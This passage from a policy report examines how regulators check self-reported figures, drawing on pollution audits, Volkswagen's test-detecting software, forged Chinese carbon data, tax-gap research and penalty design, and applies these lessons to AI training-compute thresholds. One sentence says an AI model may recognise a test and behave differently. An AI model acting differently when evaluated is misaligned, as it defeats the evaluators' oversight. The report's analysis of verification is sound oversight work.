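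Plants in the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which rarely closed plants for small violations but often did for extreme ones. More truthful reports changed behaviour only at plants that expected to be penalised for what the reports showed.

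The study cannot show how much each part of the package contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise that part. They also warn that auditors and the people checking them might eventually learn to collude. The average fall in pollution depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it shrinks to 0.11–0.14 standard deviations when the influence of extreme readings is limited. The effect on false reports is much larger and more certain.

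### A cheating car, forged coal tests and missed leaks

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests without falsifying any test result. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Volkswagen's cars nevertheless passed the official laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

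Volkswagen's software recognised the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. The road tests revealed the gap but not its cause. The company blamed technical problems and offered a recall. It admitted to the software only in September 2015, after regulators had kept testing and threatened not to approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

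China opened its national carbon market in 2021 with more than 2,000 power companies. The environment ministry sent inspection teams to check the quality of companies' reports, and in March 2022 it named four consulting and testing firms that it accused of falsifying carbon data, for example by altering laboratory reports and faking coal samples.

The market's rules had made such forgery profitable. A plant that did not test its coal had to assume a carbon content of 0.03356 tonnes per gigajoule, about 30% above the standard international figure for ordinary bituminous coal. A plant that emitted 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would then have reported 6.5 million. At around 50 yuan a tonne, near the market price at the time, the extra 1.5 million tonnes were worth 75 million yuan. The high default gave companies a reason either to test their coal or to invent the results. The ministry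 lowered the default by 8% later in 2022, which made forgery less profitable. A harsh default needs an equally strict check on the data that replaces it, such as the monitor tests in Part 75.

Official estimates of methane from American oil and gas show that figures can be badly wrong without any fraud. Governments have traditionally compiled emissions inventories by counting equipment and multiplying the count of each type by a standard emission rate. Sherwin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) combined about a million aerial measurements of sites in six oil and gas regions. They estimated that 2.95% of the gas produced there escaped, roughly three times the rate in the national inventory. In most of the surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites caused at least half of the emissions from wells. An average rate based on ordinary equipment can easily miss a few enormous leaks. In 2018, Alvarez and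 colleagues, using mostly ground measurements, had estimated that national emissions were about 60% above the official figure.

| Case | Noise | Honest bias | Fraud | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits | Pollution changes from day to day | Probably small, because both sides used the same methods | Auditors invented readings | Repeat measurements by people the plants did not pay |
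| Volkswagen | Traffic, weather and driving style | Laboratory tests are gentler than real driving | Software that detected the test | Road tests by outsiders |
| China's coal data | Coal varies between samples | The default overstated carbon content on purpose | Altered reports and fake samples | Government inspections |
| US methane | Leaks start and stop | Standard rates missed rare, very large leaks | Not needed to explain the gap | Aircraft surveys |

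In each of these cases, someone had to collect new evidence or go back to the original records, because a closer reading of the company's own report would not have been enough.

### The fight over America's emissions data

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has collected yearly figures from thousands of large sites since 2010. The eCFR's *Procedures for estimating missing data* applies Part 75's missing-data rules to power plants in the programme. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened the programme's methane rules to require more direct measurement and the reporting of very large leaks.

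In September 2025 the EPA reversed course, proposing to end reporting for most industries and to suspend it until 2034 for the oil and gas operations that Congress requires to report. Santarsiero (2026) reports in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America’s Greenhouse Gas Data* that the struggle was still going on in August 2026. New accounts showed the oil and gas industry trying to weaken the methane rules while trying to save the reporting system, which it relies on.

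If the programme ends, aircraft and satellites can still find leaks, but researchers will have fewer company figures to compare with those measurements. Power plants would continue to monitor their stacks under Part 75, because it is a separate set of rules.

### What carries over to AI

European rules demand more accuracy from larger emitters, an approach that does not suit a threshold rule. In a carbon market, a 1% error costs more at a larger plant, but an error in training compute matters only if it moves a model across the threshold. Accuracy tiers for AI would therefore depend on how close a model is to the threshold. The European cost formula could still help if it used the chance of misclassifying a model instead of tonnes of emissions.

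Conservative substitution fits AI better. Suppose a developer used 5 million hours on H100 chips but kept no record of utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the total would be about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the rule required developers without records to assume 60%, the top of the typical range, the total would be 1.07 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. The developer could avoid the 60% assumption by measuring its chips' performance. China's experience suggests that officials would also need to see the original logs, because a developer could otherwise avoid the assumption by inventing a figure of 40%.

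Paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random, as Gujarat did, could also work for AI. There are so few frontier developers that officials could repeat part of every audit, rather than checking only 20% of audits. But auditing these developers would take rare skills, and an auditor with only two or three possible clients may hesitate to offend any of them, even if a central fund pays the fee.

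Inspectors in Gujarat could return ten days later and sample the same chimney, but an auditor cannot measure a training run's compute again after it has finished. The auditor has to rely on records the developer kept, or rerun a few jobs to see how fast the chips work. Capability is easier to check again because the model still exists. Volkswagen's case shows why the second test should not resemble the first, especially since an AI model may recognise a test even if nobody designed it to.

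Bunching will be much harder to detect among AI models than among hundreds of factories. If 15 models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across a factor of ten around the threshold, about two should fall between 75% and 100% of it. Even with honest reports, a suspicious-looking cluster of four or more would appear there about 11% of the time. A developer may also have deliberately trained a smaller model to stay below the threshold, which is legal. Officials would have to examine each case near the threshold.

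Emissions inspectors also have physical standards that AI regulators lack. They can test a monitor with bottled gas of known concentration, and they can check a plant's reported carbon dioxide against its fuel purchases, because burning fuel turns nearly all of its carbon into carbon dioxide. Electricity use is a weaker check on computation, because the same amount of electricity can produce very different numbers of operations depending on the chips, the number format and the utilisation. Regulators could approximate a physical standard by running a training job with a known number of operations on a developer's chips and comparing that number with the developer's logs. This would test how accurately the logs count operations, but it would not show whether the developer had left a job out.

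AI capability has no such reference measurement. Regulators can say that a stack monitor is 10% wrong because emissions have an agreed unit and there is a better instrument to compare the monitor with. Two tests of an AI model's ability to attack computer networks may disagree because they measure different skills, and there is no more accurate test to show which is right. A law could limit the random error on one named test, but a Part 75-style accuracy limit could not control how far that test's score is from the model's true ability.

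## What does tax self-assessment show about self-reported figures?

Tax authorities, like AI regulators, often have no more accurate measurement to check a report against. The United States and many other countries therefore rely on self-assessment: taxpayers work out how much they owe, sign a statement that the figures are true, and pay. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) accepts nearly all returns as filed and audits well under 1% of individuals in a typical year. Taxpayers paid $5.3 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, a record before adjusting for inflation (Cohn 2026, *IRS tax revenue reaches record high, but enforcement fell*).

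AI developers assess themselves, as taxpayers do, when they calculate their own training compute and use the result to decide whether a law applies to them. Tax researchers have had decades to compare what people reported with information from other sources.

### Misreporting depends on who else reports

The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) estimates that $696 billion, or 15% of all the tax owed for 2022, was not paid on time. Returns that understated the tax accounted for $539 billion of this. How much income people misreport depends heavily on how much information the IRS gets about it from others.

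| Income | Who else reports it to the IRS | Share misreported | Tax lost in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, salaries and tips | The employer, who also withholds the tax | 1% | $9 billion |
| Interest, dividends, pensions and similar | The bank or other payer | 6% | $22 billion |
| Sole traders' profits, farm income, rents and similar | Nobody, or almost nobody | 55% | $179 billion |

Partnership income and capital gains, on which the IRS gets partial reports, account for most of another $71 billion.

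The IRS calculates the misreported share by subtracting overstatements from understatements and dividing by what people should have reported. Random mistakes therefore largely cancel out, so the 55% measures systematic underreporting.

The percentages come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016. To get the dollar figures for 2022, the IRS assumed that people still misreported at the same rates. In its announcement, the IRS (2024) said that compliance had remained steady and that the gap had grown with the economy, not because taxpayers behaved differently. But a projection that assumes constant behaviour could hardly have shown anything else. The next update was due in autumn 2025. It is late, according to Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, who was the agency's chief data officer when it published the 2022 figures. EconoTimes' *Delayed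 IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* shows that the 2022 figures were still the most recent on 17 November 2026. (The $606 billion is the part of the gap that the IRS never expects to collect.)

Auditors also miss some income, especially cash, so IRS statisticians add an estimate of the missed amount. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) gives no standard errors because the estimates combine too many different methods for the agency to calculate them. According to the Government Accountability Office, the IRS is still working with an outside group on a better way to estimate what audits miss. The 55% figure therefore depends partly on a statistical model, but the model would have to be very wrong for the true figure to be near 1%.

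Much of the tax gap may not be fraud. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that the federal government loses $116 billion to $304 billion a year to fraud. Even the upper figure is less than half of the 2022 gap, although the two estimates don't cover exactly the same things.

If AI developers understated their compute by the same percentages, a threshold rule would miss almost no models at 1%, about one at 6% and about 17 at 55%. This assumes 50 models per factor of ten in compute, as in the earlier examples.

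The last figure is probably too pessimistic for compute, because profit is easier to distort. Profit is the difference between two larger numbers. If a sole trader with $100,000 in sales and $80,000 in costs leaves out $11,000 of sales, that hides 11% of the sales but 55% of the $20,000 profit. Training compute is a product of several numbers, so leaving out 11% of the chip-hours lowers the total by the same 11%. To hide 55% of its compute, a developer would have to leave out more than half of the work or badly misstate how fast its chips ran.

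### Audits and warning letters in Denmark

The American figures cannot show that third-party reporting makes people more honest. People who want to hide income may choose work that pays in cash, and a sole trader's accounts are harder to get right than a payslip.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied the same question in an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income-tax filers. Auditors thoroughly examined the returns of a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year, the tax authority sent warning letters to randomly chosen people in both groups. Some letters said an audit was certain, and others said half of the recipients would be audited.

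The Danish audits found that taxpayers had failed to report about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and others had already reported to the tax authority, and about 42% of the income that nobody else reported. Evasion was low overall because most Danish income is reported by others. Nearly all Danes with self-reported income also have some income that others report, so the difference can't come entirely from dishonest people choosing jobs where they report their own income.

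An audit the year before or a warning letter led people to report more of the income that only they knew about. Neither affected income that others had reported, because there was almost nothing left to correct. Audit threats therefore work only on the part of the return where people can cheat, and in Denmark, reports from others had already removed most opportunities to do so.

Kleven and colleagues randomised the audits and the letters, but not which income third parties reported. The evidence that threats raise reported income is therefore stronger than the evidence that independent reports matter more, though the difference between 0.3% and 42% is hard to explain in any other way.

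### Who could report on an AI developer?

Employers report wages accurately partly because they can deduct them from taxable profit. An employer that helped a worker hide income would usually lose that deduction. A cloud provider has a similar incentive to record every chip-hour, since it wants to be paid for them all. Reporting by the cloud provider could therefore work somewhat like wage reporting when a developer rents its chips from an unrelated company. A developer that owns its chips, data centre and job logs, as some of the largest do, is more like a sole trader reporting their own income.

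There are so few frontier developers that AI regulators, unlike tax authorities, could audit all of them every year. Developers would then have much more reason than ordinary taxpayers to expect an audit, and the Danish letters suggest that this expectation would raise the figures they report. But an auditor who has only the developer's own logs faces the same difficulty as one examining a cash business, and the IRS still does not know how much its auditors miss in such cases. Even annual audits would therefore need some evidence from outside the company.

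### Ecuador's firms corrected one line and changed another

Independent information also has less effect if it covers only part of the calculation. In 2011, Ecuador's tax authority began large-scale checks of company tax returns, comparing each firm's reported revenue with what its business customers, banks, card companies and the customs service had reported. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that 24% of the returns that could be checked showed less revenue than these sources. The true share was probably higher, because the sources missed most cash sales.

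Ecuador's tax authority emailed almost 8,000 notices about returns from earlier years and asked the firms to file corrected ones. Only 11% to 19% did so, depending on the round. Some emails never arrived, but many firms probably saw little risk in ignoring the notices. By law, the authority could prosecute a firm for not responding only if it had delivered the notice by hand, and it couldn't afford to do that for so many notices.

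In two of the three rounds, the notice stated how much revenue the authority knew about. More than a third of the firms that filed corrections in those rounds reported exactly that amount, and firms that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. But they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue, so they owed hardly any more tax.

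In a sample notice, the tax authority reported finding $255,300 in revenue for a firm that had declared $190,500. A typical firm that responded would have added about $60,000 to its revenue and $58,000 to its costs, raising its taxable profit by only a little over $2,000. Firms most often put the new costs under "Other Administrative Costs", a category officials could hardly check without a full audit.

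Some of these costs may have been real. A firm that hides sales may also leave out the matching costs so that its profit looks normal for its size, and 26% of returns did show lower costs than suppliers and customs records implied. But Carrillo and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the firms were mostly correcting honest mistakes. More than a quarter of the firms that received notices had originally reported no revenue. If a firm had simply forgotten some of its business, the forgotten part should also have been about as profitable as the rest, but the profitability of the two parts was unrelated.

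The study has no randomly chosen comparison group, so its estimates assume that the firms would not have filed corrections without a notice. This is reasonable, since firms that received no notice almost never filed one. Because the returns covered years that were already over, the firms could only have changed what they reported, not what they had done.

Weak enforcement explains the low response rate, but probably not the shift from revenue to costs. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) describes a study by Slemrod and colleagues in which small American businesses did much the same after card companies began reporting the businesses' sales to the IRS. They reported higher expenses, and their taxable income barely changed.

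An AI developer could do this with utilisation. Suppose it reports 5.5 million hours on H100 chips at 45% utilisation, or 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The cloud provider's bills then show 7 million hours, which would raise the total to 1.12 × 10^25 and put the model above the European threshold. The developer could accept the higher number of hours but lower its utilisation figure to 38%, which would bring the total down to 9.5 × 10^24. It could also keep the 45% and say that the extra 1.5 million hours were used for failed experiments, which the European Commission's rules often exclude. Either explanation might be true, and a regulator couldn't tell from the bills.

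The notices in Ecuador's other round suggest a way to make such changes harder. The authority told firms that there was a discrepancy but not how large it was, and firms that raised their reported revenue did so by only 36 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. This added less to reported revenue than the later rounds did, but it showed the authority that many firms were still under-reporting after supposedly correcting their returns. The later rounds concealed this because the authority disclosed its own figure and firms copied it, so their answers contained no independent information. A regulator with a cloud provider's figures could therefore ask the developer for its chip-hours, utilisation and list of jobs before revealing what it already knows. If the developer later changes its utilisation by just enough to stay under the threshold, the regulator will have the original figure to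 compare it with.

### Spanish firms stayed just below the line

A threshold also gives people a reason to adjust the number it depends on. In Spain, a special unit of the tax authority monitors companies with annual revenue above €6 million. A firm that crosses that line faces the same tax rates and filing rules as before. The only change is more scrutiny, because the unit has more auditors per company than the rest of the authority. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that firms bunched just under €6 million.

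The 2015 version of the study used company accounts from 1995 to 2007 to estimate how many firms would have reported each level of revenue without the threshold. The firms that bunched just below it had lowered their reported revenue by an average of €276,000 to €520,000, or about 5% to 9%.

These firms could have stayed below the line legally by selling less. To test whether they did, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez compared what firms on each side of the line spent on materials and wages relative to revenue. Firms that held back sales would have been unusually productive, needing less of both for each euro of revenue, so both ratios should have been markedly higher just above the line than just below it. The wage ratio was higher just above the line, but the materials ratio was sharply lower. This pattern fits firms that hid some of their sales, exaggerated their material costs and paid some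 wages off the books, though some firms may also have limited their sales.

Bunching was stronger in industries that sell mostly to other businesses, such as heavy manufacturing and wholesale, than among shops, restaurants and hotels. Sales to businesses leave more records, but those records only expose hidden sales if someone checks them. The special unit's auditors could compare a manufacturer's sales with its customers' purchases, so manufacturers had more reason than restaurants to avoid the unit.

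The Spanish results weaken the case that revenue is a reliable trigger, because these firms underreported revenue in accounts they filed with both a public registry and the tax authority. If AI developers underreported to a similar extent, companies with true revenue of up to about $525 million to $550 million could stay below the $500 million line in the American state laws. The effect would probably be small, because few companies are likely to be in that narrow range, and one of that size usually has outside investors and auditors, unlike many firms with €6 million in sales.

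If AI developers lowered their reported compute by only 5% to 9%, a compute threshold would miss one or two models, assuming there are 50 models per factor of ten in compute. But developers can lower their totals much further by choosing which activities to count. They also have more to gain from a lower figure than the Spanish firms did, because crossing the threshold brings new legal duties as well as closer attention.

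Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez could see the cluster of firms just below the threshold only because those firms also had to file accounts. California doesn't require developers to report compute, so officials there could not look for a similar cluster. Requiring figures only from developers above 10^26 operations would not help, because any cluster would be below that threshold. Officials would need totals from developers below it too, perhaps down to a third of the threshold. With so few models, the totals might still not reveal a pattern, but officials could at least check each one.

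The difference between manufacturers and restaurants also matters for the design of AI rules. If cloud providers had to report only on developers above the threshold, a developer that rents its chips would have more reason to stay below it than one that owns them, because crossing it would make the renter's records useful to officials. Requiring reports on developers on both sides of the threshold would remove this extra reason. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez similarly estimate that Spain would gain from extending close monitoring to smaller firms.

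### How tax law treats estimates

Some figures on a tax return can only be estimates. If a collector gives a painting to a museum and deducts its value, nobody knows exactly what it would have sold for. Section 6662 of the US tax code allows for this by starting its penalty for overvaluing property at 150% of the correct value. The penalty is 20% of the tax underpaid as a result, or 40% if the claimed value is at least 200% of the correct one. Neither rate applies unless the underpaid tax is more than $5,000, or $10,000 for most corporations.

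Suppose the painting is worth $100,000 and the collector pays tax at 35%.

| Value claimed | Tax underpaid | Valuation penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $140,000 | $14,000 | None |
| $150,000 | $17,500 | $3,500 |
| $200,000 | $35,000 | $14,000 |

If the IRS finds the error, the collector who claims $140,000 still has to pay the missing $14,000 with interest, and could face a different penalty for carelessness. The tolerance limits the punishment but does not change the tax due.

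For estates and gifts, the penalty begins when the reported value is 65% or less of the correct one, and doubles at 40% or less. This case is closer to AI reporting, because the taxpayer and the developer both gain from a low figure. If errors in compute reports were as small as the Commission's 30% margin implies, fewer than one in a thousand honest reports would give 65% or less of the true total. With threefold noise, about a quarter would, and the same penalty would punish many developers for ordinary error.

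A compute rule could copy the tax penalty, but only if it also required officials to correct the developer's status. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.2 × 10^25 has reported 67% of the true total, so it would escape the penalty. In tax, that would cost the government little, because it could still collect the full amount once it found the mistake. Under a threshold rule, the developer would avoid every systemic-risk duty unless officials also reclassified the model as above the threshold. They should therefore do so however small or innocent the error was, and consider its size only when deciding on a fine.

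Tax law also allows for estimates that people make before they can know the answer. Americans who have no employer to withhold their tax must pay it in instalments during the year, when they may have little idea what they will earn. Under section 6654 of the tax code, they avoid the penalty for underpaying if they pay at least 90% of the current year's tax or 100% of the previous year's, whichever is less. The 100% figure rises to 110% for people whose income in the previous year was above $150,000. Such a rule is called a safe harbour, because anyone who follows it avoids the penalty however wrong their estimate was.

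For example, a consultant who owed $40,000 last year on an income of $180,000 can pay $44,000 in instalments this year. If this year's bill turns out to be $100,000, the consultant owes the other $56,000 when the return is due, but no underpayment penalty. The consultant doesn't need to forecast this year's income, and the IRS can check the safe harbour against a return it already has.

AI developers face a similar problem, because the Commission expects them to estimate a model's compute before the main training run begins. A safe harbour based on last year's total would work poorly, because training runs grow so quickly that a developer could rely on the figure for an old, small model while training a much larger one.

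Last year's utilisation would work better, since it changes more slowly and the developer has already measured it. Suppose a developer achieved 38% utilisation on its previous large run and plans to use 6.8 million H100-hours for the next one. Its estimate would be 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold of 10^25. If the chips then run at 43% utilisation, the total will be 1.04 × 10^25. Under a safe harbour, the developer would take on the full duties as soon as its measurements showed that the run would pass the threshold, but would face no fine for the earlier estimate. It would lose that protection if it had planned a change it knew would make the chips faster, such as a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

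## How should attestations and penalties treat honest error and false reports?

An attestation is a signed statement by a responsible person that a reported figure is true to the best of their knowledge. A well-drafted one lets officials punish lies without punishing every number that turns out to be wrong. Americans, for example, sign their tax returns "under penalties of perjury", so a person who knowingly files a false figure can face prosecution. Training compute figures usually have no such signature. The European Commission asks for an estimate that meets its 30% margin in the "providers' best judgement", which means a company's judgement rather than a particular person's.

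### What a signature adds to a number

Suppose a developer reports that training a model took 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and an auditor later finds that it took 1.05 × 10^25. If the report gives only the number, the auditor can tell only that the developer was wrong. A more informative attestation could have read: "To the best of my knowledge, after checking the job logs, training this model took 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP under the Commission's definition. We multiplied logged chip-hours by measured utilisation. I expect the true total to be within 25% of this figure, and I know of no training stage that it leaves out."

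The auditor can check each of these sentences. An executive who signed in good faith made a true statement even if the total was wrong, but signing while knowing that the figure left out a month of reinforcement learning was a false statement, even if the total was within the margin. The law can also make signatories liable for recklessness, meaning that they signed without caring whether the statement was true, so that executives can't avoid liability by asking no questions.

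The best-known example of this approach is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of any company that files reports with the US securities regulator to certify that, to their knowledge, each report contains no materially false statements. They must also certify that they have evaluated the company's internal controls, the routines meant to catch errors before publication, and have told the auditors about serious weaknesses.

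The version of SB 1047 in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required AI developers to certify every year that they complied with the bill. New York's RAISE Act originally banned large developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in the documents it required, according to the copy in the legal database CounselStack.

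| Wording | Who vouches for it | What they state | When it is punishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2025 | The company | The compute estimate is within 30%, in its best judgement | If the company intentionally or negligently broke the AI Act or gave officials incorrect information |
| SB 1047, April 2024 version | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | The company complies with the law | Under the law of perjury |
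| RAISE Act, original version | The company | Its safety documents are not false or misleading | If it knew they were |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Chief executive and chief financial officer | The accounts contain no material untruth they know of, and they have evaluated the controls | Up to 10 years in prison and $1 million for a knowing falsehood; 20 years and $5 million for a wilful one |

New York has since adopted California's wording. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the ban no longer includes "knowingly", but it exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The ban can therefore apply to careless statements, because an honest but unreasonable statement is not exempt. However, it covers only statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages that risk, and whether it follows its safety framework, so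 it probably doesn't cover a false compute total.

### Did certification make company accounts more honest?

In June 2002, shortly before Sarbanes-Oxley, the US securities regulator ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that investors hardly reacted to whether a company's executives certified on time. Hirtle (2006) found a small rise in share prices when bank executives certified, perhaps because outsiders find banks' accounts unusually hard to judge. Both studies measured what investors believed, so neither shows whether the accounts became more accurate.

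*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) examined company accounts and found that after 2002, companies made less use of accounting judgements, such as estimates of unpaid bills, to improve their reported profits. But they more often changed how they ran the business for the same purpose, for example by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The drop in accounting tricks is encouraging, but it can't all be credited to certification, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created a new body to oversee auditors, and the scandals had frightened executives and auditors.

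AI developers might respond similarly if their executives had to sign for their compute totals. Instead of omitting work that counts, a developer might move work into categories that don't count, for instance by publishing its synthetic data. Its reports would then be true, but its totals would still be lower than if it hadn't moved the work.

Prosecutors also have to prove what a signatory knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried for false certification under Sarbanes-Oxley. The company had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, and several of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. He said they had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

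AI companies could make that defence harder by having whoever produces each part of the total sign for that part. The manager of the computing cluster could sign for chip-hours, the head of training for utilisation, and the data team for synthetic data. The executive who signs for the total would then have those signed statements on file.

There is little reason to expect signing alone to make reports more honest. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported that people, including drivers reporting their mileage to an insurer, were more honest when they signed a form before filling it in. The same researchers failed to reproduce the effect in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after others found strong evidence that someone had fabricated the mileage data. A compute attestation is more likely to work by prompting checks and creating liability.

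### When does under-reporting pay?

A company that cares only about money will report truthfully if the expected fine for lying is larger than the gain:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that officials detect the false report and impose a fine, F is the fine, and G is what the developer gains by under-reporting. The economist Gary Becker popularized this approach to punishment in 1968.

A single fine of $1 million cannot deter a developer that would save $5 million in staff time, testing and paperwork by staying below a threshold, because the developer comes out $4 million ahead even if officials always catch it. The European maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. At that level, the chance of detection needs to be only 5/300, or about 1.7%, for the expected fine to match the $5 million saving.

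If a developer that is caught must also do the work it skipped, it loses the $5 million saving as well as paying the fine, and the condition becomes p × (F + G) > G. A $1 million fine is then enough if detection is more than 83% likely. A rule that always corrects a developer's status and makes it complete missed tests and reports can therefore work with smaller fines. This helps less when a duty is only valuable if done on time, as with a safety test that should have happened before release.

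The 1.7% figure is optimistic because regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. If the typical fine were a tenth of the maximum, or $30 million, the developer would need to expect a 17% chance of paying it to be deterred. The gain from a false report may also be much larger than the cost of compliance. If the extra duties would delay by one month a model that earns $200 million a month, even the full $300 million fine would need a 67% chance of detection to deter the developer.

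A low cap on the penalty for each violation can be more effective when violations add up. Under SB 53, a large developer that wrongly treats itself as exempt might fail in one year to publish a safety framework and two transparency reports, and to send the state four quarterly summaries. If a court treated each missing document as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $7 million, and a chance of detection above about 71% would make the expected penalty larger than the $5 million saving. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so a developer could argue that it made only one mistake.

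Bad publicity may cost a company more than the fine, depending on whom the misconduct harms. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, estimated that American companies caught misstating their accounts lost over 7.5 times as much through damaged reputations as through legal penalties. But Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, which leaves little or no reputational loss. This is probably because investors stop trusting a company that deceived them, while pollution mostly harms people who don't do business with the polluter. A false compute total is closer to pollution, because a customer may not care whether a good model took 9 × 10^24 or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

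Fines also fall on shareholders, who probably had nothing to do with the report, while the manager who approved it may keep a bonus for an early release. Making the signatory personally liable addresses this. Regulators could also require the developer to pay for independent measurement of its compute for a few years, instead of letting it measure its own.

### Why punishing every error does harm

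Fining every wrong figure would spare officials from having to prove what anyone knew, but it can go wrong when people aren't sure which side of a legal line they are on. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) explains why. A chance of escaping punishment tempts people to do less than the law requires, but extra caution also lowers their chance of punishment, which can lead them to do more. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the penalty and how uncertain people are.

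Suppose officials always discover a model's true total and impose a $300 million fine on any developer that wrongly treated the model as exempt, even by honest mistake. A developer will then accept duties that cost $5 million whenever it sees more than a 1.7% chance that the true total is above 10^25. If models are spread evenly around the threshold, the developer will accept the duties for any estimate above about 7.5 × 10^24 with 30% noise, and above 2.4 × 10^24 with threefold noise. The corresponding limits calculated earlier for a regulator who considers a missed case ten times as harmful as a wrong inclusion were higher, at 8.4 × 10^24 and 4.1 × 10^24, so the fine would bring in many models that even this cautious regulator would leave out.

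A small and uncertain fine has the opposite effect. If the fine is $15 million and officials discover half of the mistakes, the developer will accept the duties only when its training compute is at least 67% likely to be above the threshold. Its estimate would have to exceed 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP with 30% noise, or 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP with threefold noise.

Fining honest developers also weakens the incentive to be honest. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, point out that deterrence depends on the difference between the penalty people expect if they break the law and the penalty they expect if they obey it. A check that flags 5% of honest reports narrows this difference if every flagged developer has to pay. The table uses the detection rates given earlier for a developer that gains $5 million by reporting half its compute.

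| Accuracy of the outside check | False report flagged | Fine needed if officials fine only false reports | Fine needed if they fine every flagged report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the developer's | 94% | $5.3 million | $5.6 million |
| Within a factor of 3 | 17% | $29 million | about $40 million |
| Within a factor of 10 | 8% | $63 million | about $170 million |

Officials can deter false reports with a smaller fine if they measure more accurately. With a rough check, they would need almost three times the fine that an accurate check requires to deter the same lie, and one honest developer in twenty would pay it. With an accurate check, it hardly matters whether officials also fine the honest developers it flags.

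A developer that expects a fine for any mistake also has a reason not to look for mistakes after filing. If an engineer finds six months later that the report left out a batch of chip-hours, the company's lawyers may prefer that nobody record the error.

### A graduated scale of penalties

These arguments support scaling the penalty according to why the figure was wrong. But every developer whose corrected total is above the threshold takes on the duties, whatever the reason for the error.

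| What officials find | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The true total is within the stated margin, and the report includes everything the signatory knew it should | None |
| The error is larger, but the developer used a reasonable method and documented it | None; correct the figure and complete any missed work |
| The developer was careless, for example by not checking its logs for later training stages | A surcharge larger than what it saved by not taking care |
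| Someone knowingly or recklessly reported a false figure | A heavy fine based on turnover, and personal liability for the signatory |
| The developer corrects the figure before officials ask about it | None for an honest error reported promptly; a reduced charge otherwise |

The deterrence condition gives a rough size for the surcharge. Suppose careful measurement would have cost $200,000 and an auditor would notice its absence one time in five. The surcharge would then have to exceed $1 million, on top of the cost of any duties the developer avoided. Deliberate false reports require a much larger surcharge because a liar tries to avoid detection, which lowers the probability of being caught, p.

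Kaplow and Shavell's other 1994 paper, *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, shows that offenders will report themselves if doing so costs slightly less than the penalty they expect from staying silent. Officials can use this result to help set the discount for coming forward. A developer that lied and faces a 17% chance of a $30 million fine expects to pay $5.1 million. If officials accept just under that amount from any developer that comes forward before an investigation, lying remains about as unattractive as before. Officials also save the cost of investigating and learn sooner that the model is above the threshold.

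The discount for correcting a report shouldn't eliminate the penalty for a deliberate lie. If it did, a developer could under-report, skip its duties during the model's most profitable months and file a correction just before an audit. Correcting an honest mistake can carry no penalty, because there was no decision to deter. Officials will sometimes struggle to tell lies from mistakes. A deadline for corrections would help, such as 30 days from when the company's own records first show the problem, but only if the company couldn't quietly delete those records.

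### Does a tolerance invite low reports?

A fair objection is that developers will report figures at the favourable end of any error margin. A developer with a true total of 1.25 × 10^25 could report 9.8 × 10^24, within the Commission's margin, and avoid both the duties and any penalty.

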